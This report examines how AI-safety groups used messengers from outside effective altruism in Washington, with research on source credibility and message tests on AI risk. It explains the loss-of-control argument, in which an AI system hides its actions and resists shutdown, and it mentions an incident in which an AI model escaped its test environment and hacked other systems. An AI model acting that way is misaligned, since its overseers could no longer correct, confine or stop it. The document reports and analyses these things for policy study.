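# Messengers from outside effective altruism in the Washington debate on AI risk

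## Why AI safety groups looked for other messengers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in Oxford around 2009, that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and donors close to the movement have funded part of the research and advocacy on those risks. Their central worry is that people could permanently lose control of AI systems. Opponents in Washington have used the movement's name to dismiss that worry. A growing share of the warnings has come from people who became known outside the movement, such as prize-winning computer scientists, a retired admiral, clergy, and populists allied with President Trump. AI safety organisations recruited some of these people, and how much that matters is in dispute.

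### The movement and its argument

EA started with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, write that the idea was to treat giving like a mathematical problem and ask which causes save the most lives per dollar. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were typical answers. AI became a concern largely through the movement's "longtermists". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes them as making it a top priority to protect future generations from catastrophe. For someone who counts people not yet born, even a small chance of human extinction can outweigh most present harms. Many members went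 to work at the leading AI companies. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for research and policy work.

The loss-of-control argument begins with companies' attempts to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work and can plan and act on their own. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intended. A system whose goals conflicted with theirs would have reason to hide what it does and to resist shutdown, since being shut down would keep it from reaching those goals. If it is capable enough and has enough access to the outside world, people may be unable to correct or stop it. Building such systems before anyone can reliably set their goals therefore risks a permanent loss of control, which could lead to human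 extinction.

Experts disagree about nearly every step that could lead to humans losing control of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, names three conditions for the severe scenarios. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Sceptics deny that the capabilities will arrive, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report's assessment in February 2026 was that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. Some researchers define loss of control more broadly. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers people who cede control passively, with no machine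 working against them. Misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as with a cyberattack or a weapon, is a separate matter.

None of the premises is about effective altruism, and the worry about AI is older than the movement. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing. So in principle, it should not matter who makes the case.

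### How the label took hold

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico on 13 October that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had in effect created the year before with nearly $3 million. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators who led on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal was drafting a licensing scheme for AI companies, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

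Among the critics Bordelon quoted, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with links to the foundation. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The foundation replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing them, and Horizon's director said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not select for belief in long-term risks. Yet in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while saying that it valued "ideological diversity". The reporting established that a funder with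 a declared interest paid people who worked in the offices writing the rules, but not that the fellows took instructions from the funder.

These were mostly complaints about money and priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, did criticise the argument itself, calling it "speculative science fiction" and asking how likely the claimed outcomes were. Later coverage left out his question. Four days later Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Horizon was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although it listed its fellows and their placements on its website. The conservative press also covered the fellows and put the movement's name in the headline, as in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By November 2025 the venture capitalist David Sacks,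 then Trump's adviser on AI, was blaming public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Fortune, 2025). The fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and for a time the movement's best-known donor, had made the movement's name easier to use in such attacks.

"The label" refers to the words "effective altruist" and "doomer", which opponents use to discredit a warning about AI by naming who is behind it. A senator who cannot judge the technical case has some reason to ask who is paying the people who make it. But the answer affects how far to trust those people, not whether their premises are true.

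Some members of the effective altruism (EA) movement noticed that the label could count against them. In a discussion of *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* on the movement's forum, one participant guessed that many people call themselves "EA adjacent" because listeners discount a member's opinion, as they would a Yankees fan's forecast of the World Series. When administration officials attacked EA by name in September 2026, Miller urged the movement to fight back in *Geoffrey Miller's quick takes*, and one person replied that the EA label now "feels like a liability".

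Safety groups had reasons to look for other speakers besides getting away from the effective altruism label, and any of these motives would have led them to much the same people. For a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, and the wider public had heard little of it. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, told an audience of video makers that terms like "mesa-optimizers" meant nothing to people outside the field. After Republicans took the White House and both chambers of Congress, groups that wanted a hearing also needed conservatives to speak for them, a point that the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) makes about the whole field.

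### One statement, four kinds of messenger

The clearest example of this outreach is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. An accompanying paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

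The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, was the convener, the organisation that drafts a statement, recruits signatories and publishes it. The signatories were the messengers, the people who deliver a warning, whoever wrote or paid for it. FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, opens with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The signatories from national security included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI, signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, media figures on the populist right, also signed.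 Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* describes them as Trump allies.

FLI emphasized the mix of signatories. In its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, it asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice "signing the same open letter". Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* lists the ten names at the top of the statement's front page: Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen and the former congressman Joe Crowley. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, is not among them. By mid-2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

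The letter of May 2023 was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised it a few months after receiving $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Politico, and the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Opponents could use the funding to link the letter to effective altruism, and could add that the companies stood to gain from rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the 2025 letter, whose signatories the Center for AI Safety called the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

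That breadth was possible partly because people could sign the demand without agreeing on a reason for it. The context paragraph lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, and national security as well as loss of control and extinction, and signatories gave different reasons in the press release. Moore made the loss-of-control argument, objecting to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies whose AI would groom children and make fortunes from advertising. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose objections Mowshowitz reports, thought that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global authority to enforce it. Mowshowitz, who did sign, answered that the purpose was to show a shared opinion before anyone settled the details.

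### Degrees of connection

Whether the statement came from people "without EA ties" depends on what counts as a tie. In the broad sense, an EA tie is any link between a person or group and the effective altruism movement. The strongest is membership, followed by shared staff or origins in an organisation within the movement's network, and then funding. The weakest is having been recruited or convened as a speaker by a group with such links.

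FLI can truthfully say it is not part of effective altruism, but critics can point out that it has taken the movement's money. In its *Frequently asked questions*, FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who it says has no role in its decisions. But Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* records a grant of $100,000 in March 2016, and the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts the foundation's total support at $1.9 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, co-founded FLI and has been on its board ever since.

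Mullen's connection to EA is weaker still. His signature shows only that he endorsed a statement convened by FLI, which had once received such grants. He isn't a member of the movement, and nothing about the statement suggests that money reached him. Mark Beall, another signatory, would resent even that connection. Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that officials there had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". If he is right, some of the supposed messengers had reached their views on their own, and FLI only gave them a statement to sign.

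Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped to organise the rally of 6 January 2021, leads Humans First, a conservative campaign for AI regulation. The Washington Examiner reported that it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, and that some Trump allies suspected it was astroturf, meaning a campaign that presents itself as grassroots but is run by an undisclosed organisation or funder. Kremer answered that the group had separated before she joined and had "not taken any money" from Moskovitz. Both accounts can be true, because Kremer's answer covers only the group under her leadership and not its origins. Miller describes himself as an effective altruist, a political conservative and a member of Humans First.

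### Whether it worked

Experiments that keep a message the same and change only the speaker would be direct evidence of whether the effective altruism label did less damage when people outside the movement spoke. Polls on whom Americans trust would be less direct evidence. Opponents' behavior would also help answer the question, because the change of speaker achieved more if they argued with Mullen or Benanti on the substance than if they looked for the funder behind each new name, as they did with Humans First. A friendlier reception in Congress is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI systems and public opinion were changing over the same months, and lawmakers may have moved for those reasons.

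Safety advocates have long worried that their argument would be lost or weakened when other people made it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the fear that everyday concerns could push extinction risk out of legislation altogether, though Alex McCoy of Humans First replies there that people who worry about present troubles may still "believe in Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. This dilution shows in a speaker's wording. A speaker who talks only about jobs, chatbots and children, without warning that AI systems may escape human control, has replaced the original claim. The policies a speaker supports need to be checked separately. Kremer says that stories of chatbots manipulating children drew her in, yet the letter her group released in May 2026 asked Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, a policy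 that someone worried about loss of control might also choose.

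## How the identity of a speaker changes what listeners believe

Long before the first open letter about AI, psychologists ran experiments that kept a message the same and changed only the speaker. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles, on over-the-counter antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article came in two versions that drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Each ended with the name of either a source that most of the students trusted or one that most of them did not. The submarine article named either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime work on the atomic bomb, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. About 94% of the students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about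 1% for Pravda.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, straight afterwards and again four weeks later, and 61 of them attended all three sessions. Straight after reading, a net 23.0% of cases had moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, against 6.6% when it was distrusted. For the submarine article, the figure was 36% when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to Pravda. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly, so they had understood the distrusted articles but were less often persuaded by them.

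Four weeks later, the difference between trusted and distrusted sources was gone, because students agreed less with the trusted sources than before and more with the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with who had made them. They did not expect this to happen when a speaker is so closely linked to a position that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind. Opponents who bring up effective altruism whenever someone warns about loss of control maintain that link, so safety groups can't count on people in Washington forgetting where the argument came from.

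The experiment had no version without a named source, so it could not show whether Oppenheimer's name made people believe the message more or Pravda's made them believe it less. The difference affects which speakers would help safety groups. If the effective altruism label makes listeners believe a speaker less, any speaker without the label will do, and an unknown professor would work as well as a famous admiral.

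### Why a surprising speaker can be more informative than a neutral one

Listeners may learn more from a messenger who argues against his own leanings than from a respected neutral, even if they trust the neutral more. The political scientist Randall Calvert gave a reason for this in *The value of biased information* (1985), which models a decision maker who wants the best outcome but has only imperfect advice. An adviser who leans strongly towards a policy will recommend it almost whatever the facts are, so his recommendation reveals little. If he opposes the policy, the facts must be bad enough to overcome his leaning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where such a warning alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Calvert's model also implies that a rational person should sometimes seek out advisers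 who share his leanings. A Republican senator who listens mostly to Republicans may have a good reason for it, since he learns more from their objections to his plans than from a Democrat's.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that companies are on course to lose control of advanced AI. Over 1,000 such situations, the claim would be true in 200 and false in 800. An employee of an AI safety group, whose job is to warn, would do so in 90% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. That makes 180 correct warnings and 640 mistaken ones, so a warning should raise the legislator's estimate only from 20% to 22%.

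Suppose the speaker is a retired general with no connection to the field, who would warn with probability 0.5 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. Across 200 true claims and 800 false ones, he would give 100 correct warnings and 40 mistaken ones, so his warning should raise the legislator's confidence in the claim to 71%. The general is less likely than the employee to warn of a real danger, but his warning is stronger evidence because he rarely gives one without cause.

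The legislator may then wonder whether somebody arranged the warning. Suppose he believed, before the general spoke, that there was a 50% chance a group had picked the general to deliver it, and that an arranged speaker warns 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true. In the 500 situations with an arranged speaker, there are 90 correct warnings and 360 mistaken ones. In the other 500, there are 50 correct warnings and 20 mistaken ones. Altogether, 140 of the 520 warnings, or 27%, are correct.

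| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the claim is true | Chance of a warning if it is false | Legislator's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Unexpected | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Unexpected, with even odds of being arranged | 70% | 47.5% | 27% |

Such a moderate suspicion does so much harm because hearing the warning increases it. Arranged speakers warn far more often than independent ones, so 450 of the 520 warnings come from them, and the legislator who began at even odds should now be 87% sure that this speaker was arranged. If he had looked into the speaker's independence and was still at even odds after hearing the warning, his estimate of the risk would be about 46%.

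A warning is "arranged" here only if the speaker would have given it regardless of the facts. An admiral who signs a statement at an organiser's invitation still supplies evidence if they would have refused when unconvinced. Revealing that someone organised the statement should therefore matter less when the speaker clearly had the standing and freedom to say no.

### What a listener needs to believe about a speaker

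Surprise does not help if the listener thinks the speaker is ignorant or hostile. In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) sets out the mathematics of the 1998 book he wrote with fellow political scientist Mathew McCubbins. In their basic model, a listener has to choose between two options without knowing which is better for her. A speaker, who may lie, tells her that one of them is "better" or "worse". She is unsure whether he wants the same outcome as she does, and whether he knows anything she doesn't.

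When talk has any effect in this model, speakers who share the listener's interests tell the truth, informed speakers with opposed interests lie, and the listener believes what she hears. This can only happen if she thinks the speaker is more likely than not to share her interests and has at least some chance of being informed. The first condition is easiest to explain when she is certain that he is informed. If the chance of shared interests is c, he says "better" with probability c when the option is better and 1 − c when it is worse. At c = ½, he is equally likely to say it in both cases, so she learns nothing from it.

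In Lupia and McCubbins's model, three outside forces can make up for a lack of trust: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will check the statement, and a visible cost of speaking. They tested parts of the model in the laboratory, where players earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly and took advice from someone whose interests and knowledge depended on a hidden roll of a die. They also surveyed 1,464 people by telephone about spending on prisons. Four groups heard that either the conservative talk-show host Rush Limbaugh or the liberal host Phil Donahue supported or opposed the spending, and a fifth heard no name. Lupia concluded that a shared ideology works by leading listeners to believe that the speaker usually agrees with them and knows the subject.

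Unexpected messengers can do only so much for AI safety groups, because listeners need to believe that a speaker shares their interests and knows the subject. A populist broadcaster easily meets the first condition with his own audience, but his listeners may doubt that he knows much about AI. The same audience may accept that a prize-winning computer scientist knows the subject but doubt that he shares their interests. One argument for a mixed list of signatories is that no single speaker has to meet both conditions for everyone.

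Lupia also argues that a listener who wrongly believes that a speaker shares her interests will be persuaded and may choose badly. His remedies include circulating endorsements more widely and making it easier to "follow the money". On that view, Politico helped lawmakers by reporting who paid for congressional fellows, whatever effect the reporting had on the argument about AI.

People often confuse how much a speaker sacrifices by speaking with how surprising it is that he spoke. A costly signal is a statement that requires a sacrifice the speaker would not make for a claim he doubted. The sacrifice makes a legislator less likely to hear the warning if the claim is false. The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) gives the example of Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate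 change. An engineer who gives up shares in an AI company in order to criticise it also sends a costly signal, even if every colleague expected the criticism. Signing a letter with tens of thousands of signatures requires little sacrifice from most people, however surprising their names are.

### Newspapers, death panels and climate change

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns newspapers. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2009) studies endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In its model, each newspaper has some information about the quality of the candidates and endorses the Democrat if the evidence in his favour clears a bar, p, which is lower for left-leaning papers. A reader who knows a paper's bar should raise her opinion of the Democrat after an endorsement in proportion to φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p)), where φ(p) is the height of the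 normal bell curve at p and Φ(p) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of p. This ratio rises with p, so an endorsement of the Democrat should raise her opinion more if it comes from a right-leaning paper.

Chiang and Knight estimated each newspaper's political lean from its ownership and from how its readers intended to vote before the endorsement. They put the chance that the New York Times would endorse the Democrat in 2000 at 90%, and the chance for the Dallas Morning News at 17%. By their formula, an endorsement of Al Gore from the Dallas Morning News would have carried more than seven times the weight of the one from the Times.

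To test the model, Chiang and Knight used daily surveys of 32,014 voters, 12% of whom answered after their newspaper had published its endorsement, and compared readers' answers before and after publication. The predictable endorsements, of Gore by the New York Times and of George W. Bush by the Dallas Morning News, won over less than 1% of readers, while surprising ones from the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3%. When Chiang and Knight treated all endorsements as equal, the average effect was small and statistically insignificant. The result held when they left out the most liberal and most conservative readers, and it was stronger among moderates. It weakened when they allowed each newspaper's readers to follow a separate trend, and lost significance in the most demanding specification, so the pattern is fairly solid but its exact size is uncertain.

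In their model, a biased newspaper cannot help its side on average if readers discount fully for bias, because they allow in advance for what it was likely to say. This is awkward for anyone who recruits messengers, because the same reasoning applies to the legislator. If the unexpected general stays silent, the legislator's estimate should fall from 20% to about 12%, and the average over all the warnings and silences is exactly 20%. But people notice warnings much more readily than silences, and a convener does not publish the names of those who declined.

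In 2010 opponents of President Obama's health care law spread the false story that it would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults that May for *Rumors and Health Care Reform*. Some read a news story containing the rumour. Others also read a correction that cited the American Medical Association and the retirees' organisation AARP. For some of this second group, the story ended with a further denial from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman, both of whom had helped to draft the provisions in question. Berinsky then asked participants whether the law required elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with officials.

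Among respondents given only the rumour, 45% rejected it. With a correction, between 54% and 58% did, and the differences between the corrections were within the range of chance. The speaker mattered more among respondents who passed two checks on whether they were reading carefully. In that group, 69% rejected the rumour after the Republican's denial, compared with 60% after the Democrat's and 60% after the non-partisan correction. But the difference between the Republican and the Democrat was not statistically significant, and the difference between the Republican and the non-partisan correction was borderline. The Republican's denial appeared to work best for both Democrats and Republicans, which fits Calvert's argument but not simple party loyalty.

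Two further results are less encouraging for advocates. About a week later, among the careful readers who agreed to a second interview, the share rejecting the false claim after the Republican's denial had fallen from 68% to 58%, about the same as the 57% among people who had read no story. Careful readers' support for the law was 48% after the Republican's denial and 37% after the Democrat's. An accurate statement from the expected side may therefore have turned people against the policy it was meant to defend, which would make a messenger with the wrong reputation worse than none. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes how a rational voter can similarly think better of a candidate after hearing something bad about him.

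The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested the same idea on climate change in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018). Their participants, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, read an article in which a Republican politician denied the scientific consensus. Most then read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. In the main study, with 1,338 people, the Republican correction did best in almost all comparisons, as the two wrote in The Monkey Cage. Among Republicans and independents, it raised the belief that climate change is serious by as much as 15% more than the scientists' correction did. Democrats also agreed with the science more after hearing it from a Republican than from a Democrat. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* quotes their explanation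 that such statements are "potentially costly" to a Republican and therefore more persuasive. The study measured opinions straight after reading, and Berinsky's follow-up is a reason not to assume that the gain lasted.

*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a survey experiment on COVID-19, climate change and vaccines, found weaker effects. According to PoliSciData's *Consensus Beats Partisanship*, corrections that cited a scientific consensus did no better overall than ordinary ones, and an endorsement from the reader's own party did not help. An endorsement from the opposing party made the correction less credible, which is hard to reconcile with Democrats learning more from Republicans. The most likely explanation is that an opponent persuades people when he speaks against his own side's known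 position but only irritates them when he says what they expect, though neither study was designed to test that.

### Four predictions for warnings about AI

The theory and these experiments suggest that when people from outside effective altruism warn about loss of control, unexpected sources should be the most persuasive. A conservative politician or a retired general should move listeners further than an employee of an AI safety group delivering the same text, especially listeners who already share the speaker's politics. The field evidence points to gains of a few percentage points, far smaller than the increase from 20% to 71%. The advantage should also shrink as a speaker repeats the warning. Once a general has given it at twenty hearings, listeners expect it and can infer little from his next appearance about whether anything has changed.

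Disclosing an organiser should undo much of the gain. This is the fall from 71% to 27% in the legislator's arithmetic. Earlier research described by Hovland and Weiss offers some support. An Army orientation film changed opinions less among soldiers who thought its purpose was propaganda than among those who thought it was information. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that suspicious people may simply be harder to persuade of anything, so this does not prove that suspicion caused the difference. The loss should be larger if people learn that a group wrote a speaker's lines or paid for his campaign, the kind of thing some Trump allies suspected about Humans First, than if they learn that it sent him a letter to sign.

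Signatures that one convener collected are weaker evidence than the same number of independent endorsements. If a legislator thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and two unexpected speakers are each ten times as likely to endorse it if it is true, his confidence should rise to 71% after the first endorsement and 96% after the second, provided they reached their views independently. If the second signs only because the first did, he should stay at 71%. Refusals matter too. Suppose a convener asks 100 retired generals, each of whom would sign with probability 0.5 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. Five signatures are about what a false claim would produce, so a legislator who knew about the other 95 generals should take the list as evidence against the claim. One who sees only the five names will take it as evidence for the claim. Real generals refuse for many reasons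 unrelated to whether a statement is true, but leaving out the refusals still makes the support look stronger than it is.

Finally, opponents with equal credentials should cancel the effect. If a second general tells the legislator that the claim is false, and this denial is as surprising as the first general's warning, the estimate goes back to 20%. The nearest evidence is again about climate change. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment in which messages that politicised the science undermined the effect of a scientific consensus statement for nearly all partisans. This tests the prediction only indirectly, because the messages attacked the use of science in politics and did not come from rival experts. The prediction also applies only when the denial is surprising. A denial from an AI company's lobbyist should hardly move the legislator, who would have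 expected it whether or not the danger was real.

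## Message tests on AI risk

Hovland and Weiss credited the same article to either Oppenheimer or Pravda and compared the results. Most tests of warnings about AI instead compare whole messages, so the speaker, the argument and often the publication change together, and it takes some care to work out which made the difference.

### Chief executives or a real incident

The tests closest to the Washington debate are two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in the summer of 2026. Participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they reacted to each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then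 covered catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

In July the script's reason for taking the catastrophic risks seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By Calvert's reasoning it should have convinced both groups, because a businessman who calls his own product dangerous is speaking against his interest. Conservatives may have thought that the three men were advertising the power of their products, or hoping for rules that would burden smaller rivals. In Lupia's terms, they would then have doubted that the speakers shared their interests. The warnings may also have become too familiar to surprise anyone. The focus groups can't show which explanation is right.

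For the August test, Engagious removed the three executives from the message and described an incident that had happened since the July test, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect," as a risk that had sounded like conjecture in July now sounded real.

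But the script had changed in other ways too. The July version included the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves. The August version included the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also included an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive to the rest. No group heard a script that both described the incident and named the executives, so it is unclear whether the names hurt the message or just failed to help it. Engagious did not publish the number of participants, their scores or the name of whoever paid for the work. There is too little data to be confident, but a vivid event probably moved conservatives more than three technology executives did. The tests do not show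 how they would have reacted to an admiral or to Steve Bannon.

The July groups also supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August script's proposals included government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch". Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". So a campaign could win support for a policy that suits the loss-of-control argument without persuading anyone of the argument.

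### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners have a reason to talk about something else if people can support the policy without accepting the argument about catastrophic risk. They base this partly on a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random and asking which was the most and which the least compelling reason to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. A theme that people picked as most and least compelling equally often would score about zero.

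Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least across wordings. Existential risk scored lowest, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The pollsters weighted the sample by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote, so an unrepresentative mix of respondents is unlikely to explain the low score for existential risk.

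This method produces a ranking, however, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had persuaded most people. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* shows that people can accept a warning about extinction from AI and still put it below their jobs. In that research group's earlier polling, 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of the dissenters gave, was that other problems mattered more.

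Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low ranking to the discomfort of thinking about death, a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of any personal experience to compare the danger with. They concede that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for AI. The third fits the August dial tests, where a real incident gave people something to compare the danger with. The order of the themes may have changed since the survey, which ended the day before the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. That was almost a year before September 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

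They propose mobilising people over jobs and children, then turning that pressure into general rules such as testing before release and independent audits. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. The survey didn't attribute its messages to any speaker, so it can't show whether a bishop or a general would have moved existential risk up from last place.

Critics such as Deborah Raji worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, concern about present problems remained high even after participants had seen dramatic warnings, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities.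 The participants were members of the public, though, and a congressional committee with a limited number of hearings might behave differently.

Warnings can change some opinions in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, and kept the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test. Afterward, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

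The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, partly because participants answered different questions about control before and after reading, always in the same order. The difference between the questions could therefore hide a change of mind or look like one. The finding on safety testing has the same flaw. People thought worse of AI after reading the excerpts, but it is uncertain whether they changed their minds about the claim that safety groups care about most.

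### Well-known authors and a book talk

Experts might care more than the public about an author's standing, since they know who the authorities in their field are. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which mostly concerns other technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking the misuse of AI, served as a control and mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

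Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible, which might reflect his reputation, his argument, or the fact that he wrote more soberly than Aschenbrenner. Several of the objections Field quotes are about reasoning, for instance that a trend on a graph cannot be used to predict the future.

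The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. 87 people reached the last part, or about 22 for each reading. Answers to the nine statements typically varied by a little over one point on a five-point scale, so two groups of 22 would have had to differ by about 0.7 points after reading for the result to be statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier answers would lower that figure somewhat. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

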